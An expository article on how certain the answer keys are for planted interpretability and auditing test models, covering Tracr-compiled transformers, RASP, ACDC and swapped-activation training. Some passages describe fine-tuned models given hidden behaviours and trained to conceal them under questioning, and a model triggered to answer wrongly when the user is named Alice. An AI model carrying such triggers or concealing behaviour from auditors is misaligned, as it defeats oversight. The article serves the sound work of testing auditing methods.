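# How certain is the ground truth in models built to test interpretability and auditing methods?

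## Planted models and what can be known about them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Auditors investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, with interpretability tools or just by questioning it. To test a method from either field, researchers usually put a program, a behaviour or a belief into a network, run the method on that network, and check whether it reveals what they put there. Such a network is a planted model, which many papers call a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology labs.

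Researchers have also applied the idea to image classifiers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that tied an image's category to its background, so that researchers knew in advance one thing the classifier would rely on. Since then researchers have planted a sorting algorithm, a set of false facts about baking cakes, a rule for deciding whether to buy a car and a secret geopolitical loyalty.

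Any result on a planted model depends on the researchers' statement of what they planted, so that statement should be checked as carefully as the method being tested. It may not be true of the model, or it may be only one of several true answers, in which case a method could report something else and also be right.

### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

Training adjusts an ordinary network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody chose the procedure that the weights end up implementing, and no document describes it. So when a method indicates that a model uses a particular intermediate step, there is no known answer to check that finding against.

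A model's outputs can only partly explain its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report that Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. This is strong evidence about what triggers the mistake, but it doesn't show how the network gets from a parameter name to a wrong range. Karvonen and colleagues limit their explanations to claims about behaviour. They don't use even the compelling ones as ground truth, since many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. Instead, they score methods against the measured outcomes of the prompt edits.

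Behaviour alone cannot show how a model works inside, because two networks can behave identically but work differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a model that relies on sound computation with a brittle one that reaches the same outputs by rules of thumb.

### Inside a transformer

The planted models relevant here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Many methods make claims about the parts of a network.

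A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can read from and takes the weighted average of what it reads there. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. The vector after a layer equals the vector before it, plus the outputs of the heads and the MLP. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers can read what earlier layers added to it.

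Activations are the numbers a network computes when it processes a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training an already trained model, usually on a specialised dataset.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two attention heads that together continue a repeated string. When a text contains "Durs" and later reaches "D" again, one head has already recorded, at the earlier "urs", that "D" came just before it. The other head reads that record and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

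Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means replacing its activation with another value and checking whether the output changes. The choice of replacement value affects the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but the output may go wrong just because the component was never zero during training. An average over many inputs is safer, but it can also fail. If a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling avoids that problem by using an activation that the same component produced on a different input.

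Researchers have used these tools to work out circuits in ordinary models by hand, but the published results are not always reliable as ground truth. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared six published circuit analyses with an AI agent's explanations of the same components. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the published analyses. An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%. Agreement was also suspect, because the language model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

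More careful manual work would improve such a key, but the validation would still be circular. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *INTERPBENCH* that validating a procedure for checking circuits requires seeing it separate true circuits from false ones, which requires already having some true ones. Lindner and colleagues compare the situation to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. A planted model is meant to provide a known structure for such tests.

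### What a label can be about

The researcher's statement of what a planted model contains is its label, and it serves as the answer key. The method under test is whatever technique the researcher scores against it. Labels tend to have the same form ("this model contains such-and-such"), which hides the fact that they can be about quite different things:

- the program in the weights, meaning which components compute which quantities, and in what order;
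- the rule that generated the training data;
- a behaviour under stated conditions, meaning what the model outputs when the input is of a certain kind;
- a belief, meaning a claim that the model treats as true across different questions and tasks.

In a toy task from Lindner and colleagues, a network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far, including the current one, that are "x". For the string "x a c x", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

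Tracr, a tool built by Lindner and colleagues, turns a written program directly into a network's weights. When the program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP in the network writes a 1 at every position that holds an "x" and a 0 everywhere else, and then an attention head averages those numbers over all positions up to the current one. A researcher who knows the program knows this mechanism and can work out the network's behaviour from it, at least on the inputs the program covers. She learns nothing about a rule behind the training data, because there was no training data. The network also has no way to express a belief, because its whole vocabulary is a handful of letters.

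Now suppose she knows only the rule, and trains a fresh network on random strings paired with their correct shares. She is certain of the rule because she wrote it, but she doesn't know what program the network learned. It might have learned to use the MLP and the averaging head described above. Or it might do without the MLP, because the input vectors already mark which letter stands at each position and a head could average that mark directly. The outputs would be the same, but a method that reported an "is this an x?" step in the MLP would be right about the first network and wrong about the second. Gupta and colleagues compare three networks for exactly this task: a compiled one, one trained to follow the compiled network's circuit, and one from ordinary training. Most of the weights in the compiled network are zero. The other two networks have weights that look much alike, but the circuit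 is known only for the one trained to follow the compiled network's.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model on decision rules, each a tree of yes-or-no tests on a few of ten input fields. The rules are exact. The researchers kept only models that matched their rule on more than 95% of validation examples, so each model's behaviour follows its rule closely but can depart from it on some inputs. They explicitly do not claim that the models encode their rules as decision trees.

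Knowing a model's behaviour doesn't establish which rule it follows either. Suppose a language model correctly reports the share of letters that are "x" in every test string, and the strings contain only "a", "c" and "x". Its outputs fit both "the share of letters that are x" and "the share of letters that are neither a nor c". The two rules give different answers only when a string contains another letter, such as "b".

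Beliefs are the hardest of the four to establish. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to decide by one rule and explain their decisions by another, with no input field in common. One could also imagine a model that describes the "x" task perfectly but can't count. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the problem for models with a trigger, such as one fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. This kind of training might leave the model's belief about the right answer intact and add something like a conditioned reflex. It might also change which answer the model treats as right when the trigger is present. The triggered behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which has happened, and Smith and colleagues think that determining what a fine-tuned model believes is much the same problem as determining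 what an ordinary one believes. If they are right, planting a belief tells a researcher far less about what is in the model than planting a program does.

### Correct and complete labels

A label is correct if the content it describes is in the model. It is complete if it lists everything a method could correctly report, so that any other report is a false alarm.

According to its label, the MLP in the compiled network for the "x" task marks the x's and the head averages the marks. This label is correct but incomplete. The two quantities it describes take up two of the residual stream's fourteen dimensions. The other twelve hold the input, including the letter at each position and the position's number. A method that reported "this network represents the position of each letter" would be right, even though the label leaves positions out. The researcher can complete the label by listing all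 fourteen dimensions, because the compiler names each one.

No such repair is available for a fine-tuned language model. It still contains most of what it learned before the fine-tuning, which nobody has listed, and the fine-tuning usually adds more than the label describes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which its label names. But the same training also gave each model a fictional identity, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and a further round trained it not to disclose the behaviour under questioning. A method that reported the false identity or the trained reticence would be reporting something real that the label omits. The researchers also checked for unintended behaviours, but while such checks can find some, they can't show that none remain.

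How much an incomplete label matters depends on the scoring. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, an AI investigator ends its audit with ten predictions and succeeds if any one of them matches the planted behaviour. The other nine are not penalised, so the label must be correct but need not be complete. Gupta and colleagues score algorithms on how well they separate the connections inside a circuit from those outside it. Every connection an algorithm picks from outside the labelled circuit counts against it, which is fair only if the label lists the whole circuit.

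### Where the certainty comes from

How sure a researcher can be of a label depends on how the content got into the model. The label is most certain when she writes the content directly into the weights, as with compiled transformers. It then holds by construction, apart from compiler bugs and small numerical approximations. Further training removes that guarantee. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly but encoded one of its variables differently, and they concluded that the compiler's annotations were no longer exact.

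Researchers can also plant content by training a network to contain it and then checking whether it does. Gupta and colleagues pick a circuit, assign its steps to particular components, and train the network while swapping activations between inputs. The training penalises the network when a swap inside the circuit fails to change the output as the circuit predicts, or when a swap outside the circuit changes the output at all. They stop once the network passes both tests on 100% of validation cases. This makes the circuit certain only as far as the tests go. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, some components outside it did too. This may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, or it may just reflect the known unreliability of zero ablation.

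Ground truth is weaker in most planted language models, where researchers train for the intended content and then measure whether the model learned it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, define a planted behaviour as a trigger plus a reaction, for example a military topic and a mention of submarines. They measure the expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the reaction, and the leakage rate, the same share on prompts without the trigger. Leakage averaged 0.14% across their trained models, compared with 0.02% for models without the planted behaviour. These measurements are solid, but they cover only prompts the researchers chose, and another language model judged the responses. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends validating such models on several criteria besides the target behaviour, but warns that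 these criteria are proxies that a developer could over-optimise.

Researchers have not even settled on how to measure an implanted belief. They usually implant one by fine-tuning a model on generated documents that treat the claim as true. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) then tests for the belief by asking direct questions, giving the model related tasks, challenging it, having it critique itself, and having it rate examples of the behavior the belief is about. Scores on different tests may not change together. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that rewriting the training documents in lay language weakened the implanted belief on some evaluations more than on others.

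Researchers who train a toy model on synthetic data know the rule behind the data exactly, because they wrote it. They are less certain whether the network learned the rule, which they have to measure.

| Construction | What the label is about | Where its certainty comes from | Can it be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compiled from a program | The program in the weights | Researchers wrote it into the weights | Yes, if it lists every quantity the compiler placed in the network |
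| Network trained to follow a circuit | The program, down to the level of heads and MLPs | Training imposed it, and researchers then checked it by swapping activations | For the circuit, on the inputs and ablations tested; not for the workings inside each component |
| Toy model trained on synthetic data | The rule that generated the training data | Researchers wrote the rule; they intend the network to learn it and then measure whether it did | For the data, yes; for the network, there is no guarantee |
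| Behaviour tied to a trigger by fine-tuning | A behaviour under stated conditions | Researchers intended it in training and then measured it on chosen prompts | No: earlier learning and side effects of the fine-tuning stay off the list |
| Belief implanted with synthetic documents | A belief | Researchers intended it in training and then measured it with several kinds of test | No: earlier learning stays off the list, and the documents can teach more than the one claim |

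## Compiled transformers, where the program is known

Researchers who write planted content directly into a model's weights use a compiler, usually Tracr (Lindner et al.), which turns programs written in the RASP language into transformers. How much they know about the resulting network depends on what the compiler does with the program and on whether the program does what they meant.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which was designed so that every instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program works only with sequences of the same length as its input and with square grids that relate positions to one another. It cannot loop until a condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

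A sequence operation is a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. The two built-in ones are `tokens`, which returns h, e, l, l, o on the input "hello", and `indices`, which returns the positions counted from zero, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A programmer makes new ones by applying a function to the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, 3 × `indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

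To move information between positions, she needs a selector, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which positions each position reads from. The instruction `select` builds the grid by comparing two sequences. Suppose the input has three letters, and each position has a limit: 1, 0 and 2. If every position reads from those whose index is less than its own limit, the grid is:

| | reads from 0 | reads from 1 | reads from 2 |
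|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 (limit 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| position 1 (limit 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 (limit 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The instruction `aggregate` then averages the values that each position reads. If the three positions hold 10, 20 and 30, the result is 10, 0, 15. Position 1 reads nothing and gets 0 by default, and position 2 gets the average of 10 and 20. Together the two instructions act as an attention head. Another instruction, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row. With a selector that matches identical letters, it turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs.

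Weiss and colleagues used RASP mainly to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. They also trained a transformer to copy the outputs and attention patterns of one of their programs, and it reached 99.9% test accuracy. That transformer still got its weights from training, whereas Tracr sets a model's weights without any training.

### From program to weights

Tracr accepts a slightly restricted form of RASP. The programmer must mark each variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and zeros in the rest, while a numerical variable is stored as a number in one dimension. Every input must also start with a beginning token. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to read from some token, and Tracr makes it read from the beginning token whenever the selector's row is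 empty.

The running example from the previous section, the share of letters so far that are "x", takes three lines. Lindner and colleagues call it `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first and third lines are the marking and averaging steps described earlier. The second line lets each position read from itself and all earlier positions. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

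1. It traces the program and builds a graph with a node for each operation. Here `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` both lead to `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. It can do this because the programmer declares a finite vocabulary and a maximum length in advance. If strings have at most three letters, for instance, the share of x's can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
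3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built parts. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which for categorical variables is simply a lookup table. A selector with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head: the selector fixes where the head attends, and `aggregate` fixes what it copies. Tracr also merges elementwise operations that directly follow one another.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each one comes after the parts it depends on. It does this by rules of thumb, which give a correct order but sometimes more layers than necessary.
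5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and keeps it reserved through the whole network. Then it stacks the layers.
6. It merges the parts that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer, minus the layer normalisation (a rescaling of activations) that most real models have.

### Predicting every activation

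In the compiled model's residual stream, the two dimensions for `is_x` and `frac_prevs` start at zero. The other twelve already hold the input, and one of them is always 1, which other parts of the model use as an offset.

Tracr always compiles to a transformer that starts with an attention layer and alternates between attention and MLP layers. This program needs an MLP first and an attention head second, so Tracr has to add an attention layer before them and an MLP after them. The two added layers do nothing. The whole computation on the string "x a c x" is as follows.

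| Letter | Index | `is_x`, written by the first MLP | Letters the head averages over | `frac_prevs`, written by the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 3 | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

The only approximation is in the head. For the letter "c", Tracr gives a score of 1 to each position that the selector picks (x, a and c), 0 to the later x, and 1/2 to the beginning token. It multiplies the scores by 100, and the head's softmax raises *e* to each result and divides by the total. The weight on each of the three selected letters is 1/(3 + *e*⁻⁵⁰ + *e*⁻¹⁰⁰). This is about 2 × 10⁻²³ less than 1/3, a difference far smaller than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. If no position had scored 1, the beginning token would have had the highest score and the head would have read from it.

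So the researcher knows which component computes each variable and in which layer, which direction of the residual stream holds it, and what value it has for any permitted input. She also knows which components do nothing. The first attention layer in this model is one of them, so any role a method finds for it is a false positive.

### How a compiled label can still be wrong

The program may not do what its author meant. For example, the sorting program printed by Lindner and colleagues should count, for each number in a list, how many others are smaller, and move the number to the position with that index. But the printed code compares with "less than or equal", so each number also counts itself. On the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 3, 1, 2 instead of 2, 0, 1. Positions only run from 0 to 2, so position 0 would stay empty and the 3 would have no position. The compiled model evidently does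 sort, so the slip is probably confined to the printed code.

A mistake like this makes the label false if the researcher based it on what she intended the program to do ("this model sorts numbers"). Such labels are common, since people describe models by their task. A label taken from the program's text is still true, because the network does run that text.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) is a collection of 121 small tasks for compiled models, such as replacing each element of a list with the parity of its index. A version of GPT-4 wrote correct RASP programs for 49 of the tasks, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. They then used 20 of the programs as worked examples in the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101 tasks. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, solved 57 with five attempts at each. It solved 96% when writing in Python, so the tasks themselves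 weren't too hard for it. Current models would probably do better than these 2024 ones. The result is also only indirect evidence about human error, although Thurnherr and Scheurer describe writing RASP by hand as slow and hard to learn.

They accepted a program only if it ran, matched a hand-written Python function on 1,000 random lists of up to ten elements, passed Tracr's own validator, and compiled into a transformer that matched the program on the same 1,000 lists. For the dataset, they also verified the programs manually. An error on some rare kind of list could survive the automatic tests. In principle, a proof could rule that out, and *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP that works with counts and true/false values. Such a proof would check the program, but not the compiler.

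The compiler can also go wrong. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated RASP programs at random and found that Tracr rejects some valid ones with an error. This is harmless, because no model comes out. It is worse when Tracr produces a model that doesn't match its program, which Thurnherr and Riesen report happens when a head averages a non-categorical variable over more than one position. Lindner and colleagues give the opposite restriction, that a head can average numbers over several positions but can copy a categorical variable from only one. The `frac_prevs` model in the example above correctly averages a numerical variable over up to four positions, so Thurnherr and Riesen's version can't be true in general. Lindner and colleagues' restriction also makes sense mechanically, since the average of an "a" and a "c" is half of each, and no lookup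 table has an entry for that.

Details of the label can also fail to match the network. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a variable in the program may not exist in the network. A label copied line by line from the source code would then list a variable that no method could find.

The list of possible values can also cause mistakes, because Tracr's rules of thumb guarantee that it leaves none out but may include some that never occur. Suppose a program adds two variables, one that is 1 when a letter is "x" and 0 otherwise, and one that does the same for "a". Considered separately, the variables allow sums of 0, 1 and 2, but the sum is never 2 because no letter is both "x" and "a". A dimension reserved for the value 2 would always be zero, so it would be correct to describe it either as unused or as "sum equals 2".

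Numerical functions in Tracr models are exact only at the values that permitted inputs can produce. For example, to count the ones in a selector's row, Tracr uses a head that outputs 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the count, and an MLP that converts this back into *w*. The MLP approximates the conversion with a series of linear pieces, which Tracr arranges around the possible values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Between those values, the output depends on how the pieces happen to join, not on the program. Permitted inputs never produce these in-between values, but an ablation can. Replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs, for instance, may give the MLP a number like 0.4, which doesn't correspond to any count.

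The label also covers only the declared inputs. The "x" model has no entry for letters outside its vocabulary and no index for positions beyond its maximum length.

### ACDC on compiled models

Researchers soon used the compiled models to test methods of finding circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that automates the search. It treats the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and deletes as many edges as it can.

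ACDC works backwards from the output, testing each node's incoming edges one at a time. It cuts an edge by giving the receiving node the activation that the sending node had on a different, "corrupted" input, and leaves everything else unchanged. Then it measures how far the output departs from the full model's. If the cut has increased that departure by less than a fixed threshold, the edge stays cut, and otherwise ACDC restores it. Earlier cuts stay in place while it tests later edges. The edges that remain at the end form the proposed circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller one.

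Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two Tracr models. The circuit of the "x" model has 10 edges, and the circuit of the model that reverses a list has 15. They also ran two older pruning methods, adapted to the task. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by how strongly the output responds to them. They tried a range of thresholds and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if some setting separates the true edges perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 for random guessing. But they draw the curve pessimistically between the settings they tried, so a score below 0.5 need not mean that a method does worse than guessing.

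| Model | Replacement for a cut edge | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's | activation from another input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Share of x's | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| List reversal | activation from another input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| List reversal | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With activations replaced by zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero, but it did poorly on both with activations from other inputs as replacements. The paper's main text claims that ACDC beats both other methods on list reversal, but head importance scoring did much better than ACDC on that task when the replacements came from other inputs.

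The label was the same in every row, so the gap must come from the procedure. Part of the explanation is that swapping activations between inputs can reveal an edge only if the two activations differ. The first position, for example, has the same index in every string. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed every component that depends only on position until they randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs. Replacing an activation with zero removes whatever the edge carries, including things that never change, such as a beginning token or a constant. Edges outside the circuit cause no problem for either method, because the receiving component does not use what they carry.

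Replacing activations with zeros worked perfectly on compiled models but less well on ordinary language models. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on three circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in such models. It scored 0.982, 0.853 and 0.869 with activations from other inputs, but only 0.906, 0.701 and 0.539 with zeros. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these hand-derived circuits are a less reliable ground truth than compiled programs. Lindner and colleagues themselves call a test on compiled models a minimum bar.

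### Getting the program back

A more ambitious test is to recover the whole program from the weights, and Thurnherr and Riesen trained a second network to do this. They generated random RASP programs and discarded those that Tracr couldn't compile properly or quickly, which left about 533,000 programs and their weights. Their decompiler reads each weight matrix of the compiled model as one token and writes out the program piece by piece. Its architecture is similar to that of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model.

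On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's answers compiled, 73% behaved the same as the original program, and 26% were identical to it. The gap between the last two figures is a problem for scoring. In one example, the original program and the decompiler's version differ in a single function. One takes the absolute value of a number, and the other returns the number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The number is a count, so it is never negative and the functions always agree. Tracr would probably produce the same weights for both programs, in which case the decompiler's answer would describe the network as accurately as the original does.

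Other answers among the 73% may describe a different mechanism that gives the same outputs. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% were exact duplicates. To find out which answers describe the right mechanism, a researcher could compile each one and compare the weights.

The method is also far from working on ordinary models. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and it learned only from weights that are mostly zero, unlike those that ordinary training produces. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead start from small transformers that they trained themselves. They rewrite the network as an equivalent but enormous program in a dialect of RASP,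 then cut and simplify it for as long as it keeps making the same predictions. This often gives a short, readable program for models that also work on inputs longer than those in training, but it fails for the others. Because they have no known program to compare against, they count a decompilation as faithful if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. With a compiled model, they could have checked the variables as well.

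Even with a compiled model, only some kinds of test can pick out the compiler's own variables. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) wrote two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one directly and one in smaller steps, and compiled both with Tracr. The two agree on every string of one to four letters, a total of 98 output positions. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař removed the two directions that the compiler uses and measured how the output changed. He then asked which pairs of directions could account for that change if each direction could only be turned up or down separately.

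In Lžičař's test, the compiler's own pair of directions accounted for the change almost perfectly. By his measure, pairs of the wrong named variables left at least 67% of it unexplained, but the best of 500 random pairs left only 0.9% to 5.8% unexplained, depending on the step. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. When he also allowed the two directions to mix, the test could no longer distinguish the candidates at three of the four intermediate steps. He used information from the compiler to define the change, so this is not a method for finding unknown variables. But the results show that a researcher can be certain of the variables in a compiled model and still have a test that can't distinguish them from random directions.

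### Compilers since Tracr

Tracr models are still used as benchmarks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers to compare interpretations of different networks. But Tracr does not scale well. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes an attempt to build a logic puzzle solver with Tracr, which was abandoned in favour of a new compiler, PARAT. Tracr uses a dimension for every possible position, and an operation on two categorical variables needs a table of all their combinations, which has 10,000 entries if each variable has 100 values. The compiler ALTA instead describes each MLP as a set of rules, each of which takes up one dimension. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the number of weights further by storing a yes-or-no variable in one dimension, where the original ALTA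 used two.

Tracr's networks also differ in design from current language models. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), Tracr assumes constant offsets in the MLPs, a fixed code for each position and no normalisation, and modern architectures violate all three assumptions. The paper instead compiles exact circuits into the weights of existing language models. This setting is far more realistic, but the researcher knows only the part of the model that she compiled, so her label can't be complete.

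In the most recent work, language models build the networks. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a model reads a plain-language specification and writes Python code that builds a network, without RASP or a compiler. The authors then certify the finished network, which takes little computation because its weights are small integers or short binary fractions. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models get the description and source code of a game and write out the weights of a network that plays it. One of these networks has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero, and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

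A network whose weights were written by another model resembles a compiled model, but its label is less certain. The models that write these weights often explain their design in notes first, deciding what each unit should compute and then choosing numbers to match. In Tracr, the same procedure reads the program and writes the weights, whereas nothing guarantees that a model's notes agree with the weights it writes. A researcher who wanted to use such a network as a planted model would first have to check the notes against it, unit by unit.

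## Networks trained to follow a known circuit

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own direction in the residual stream. Ordinary networks have dense weights, and many researchers think they store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to tune circuit-finding methods on networks as unrealistic as Tracr's. Realistic weights come from training, so researchers have tried to train networks that still follow a known program. How far we can trust that the program describes the trained network depends on what the training holds fixed and what the researchers check afterwards.

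### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues kept every layer of a compiled network as it was and squeezed the residual stream between the layers from *D* dimensions to a smaller number, *d*. They used a single matrix *W*, with *D* rows and *d* columns, at every layer. When a layer reads from the stream, *W* transposed expands the *d* numbers back into *D*. When a layer writes to the stream, *W* compresses what it writes. Training changes only *W*, and it minimises the sum of two losses with equal weight:

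- the output loss, which measures how far the compressed network's outputs are from the compiled network's (cross-entropy for categories, mean squared error for numbers);
- the layer loss, Σᵢ (*hᵢ*(*x*) − *ĥᵢ*(*x*))², where *hᵢ*(*x*) is the output of layer *i* in the compiled network on input *x*, and *ĥᵢ*(*x*) is the output of the same layer in the compressed network.

With the output loss alone, the network could compute the right answer in any way. The layer loss is meant to keep it to the original computation by penalizing intermediate results that differ at that layer.

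The `frac_prevs` network (the running example, which computes the share of x's so far) performed essentially as well after Lindner and colleagues reduced its 14 dimensions to 6. They could interpret *W* because they knew what each original dimension meant. With eight dimensions left, the letter "x" and the two computed variables mostly had their own directions. The position indices, only one of which is active at a time, had overlapping directions, so the network had some superposition. The other letters were gone because the task doesn't need them. The label listing all fourteen quantities was complete for the compiled network but is partly false for the compressed one, so a method that found no trace of the letter "a" there would be correct.

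Compression changed the sorting network more. Its program, `sort_unique`, computes a target position for each number and then moves the number there. The compiled network stores the target position in a block of dimensions, one for each possible position. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network seems to store as a single number. The original label would then correctly identify target position as something the network computes, but misdescribe how the activations represent it. A researcher who searched for one direction per position would not find them, and might wrongly conclude that her method had failed.

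This drift led Lindner and colleagues to stop treating the compiler's annotations as exact. It occurred even though every layer's weights were frozen and a loss term penalized it. Compression also provides only part of the realism that Gupta and colleagues want, because components that were entirely zero in the compiled network stay zero.

### Swapping activations during training

Researchers can also start with a new network and impose the circuit through the loss. Gupta and colleagues extended interchange intervention training (IIT), which requires a program with separate steps, a network to train, and an alignment that assigns each step to particular components of the network. Their program is usually a Tracr network. They align each of its MLPs with the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

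An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces the activation of one part with the activation it had on another input, the source. For example, in the `frac_prevs` task, the base could be "x a c x" and the source "c a a x". On the base, the compiled network's MLP marks the letters 1, 0, 0, 1, and its head averages the marks to output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Replacing these marks with the source's, 0, 0, 0, 1, changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The researcher makes the same swap in the network being trained, at the MLP aligned with the marking step. If that network's head reads the letters directly from the input and ignores the MLP, the output stays 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the loss is high because this doesn't match the compiled network's output.

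For a base *b*, a source *s* and a step *V* of the program, the IIT loss is:

Loss( program's output on *b* with *V* taken from *s*, network's output on *b* with the components aligned to *V* taken from *s* )

Training sums this loss over many pairs of inputs and picks a step at random each time. A separate behaviour loss compares the network's ordinary output, with nothing swapped, to the correct output.

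IIT never swaps components outside the circuit, so they can affect the output in ways the label leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is in the circuit. The aligned component outputs 3*x*, the second outputs *x*, and the third outputs 2 − *x*, so their sum is always 3*x* + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping in the aligned component's output from the source gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the program's output for 5. The network passes every IIT test, yet the third component supplies the 2, and both unaligned components respond to the input. Swapping the second component should have no effect, but it changes the output from 5 to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

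Their strict version, SIIT, adds a loss for such cases. It swaps a component that belongs to no step and penalises the network if the output moves away from the correct answer for the base:

Loss( correct output for *b*, network's output on *b* with an unaligned component taken from *s* )

In networks trained with IIT alone on the 16 main tasks, several components outside the circuit clearly affected the output when swapped. SIIT reduced most of these effects to zero or close to it.

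The strict loss stops unaligned components from varying in ways that affect the output, but they can still make a constant contribution. In the 3*x* + 2 example, the third component could output 2 on every input. Swapping it or replacing it with its average would then change nothing, but replacing it with zero would turn 3*x* + 2 into 3*x*. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that SIIT allows such constant contributions, and their zero-ablation results are roughly what one would expect if they were common. In 8 of the 16 main models, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed some outputs. In a model that tracks the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones, zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of outputs.

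Zero ablation can also make the circuit's own components look unimportant. In a model that detects spam words, zeroing them never changed the output, although swapping their activations between inputs always did. These results don't refute the labels, but they do mean that a label should be read as "these components carry everything that varies", which is weaker than "these components do everything".

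### How realistic the trained networks are

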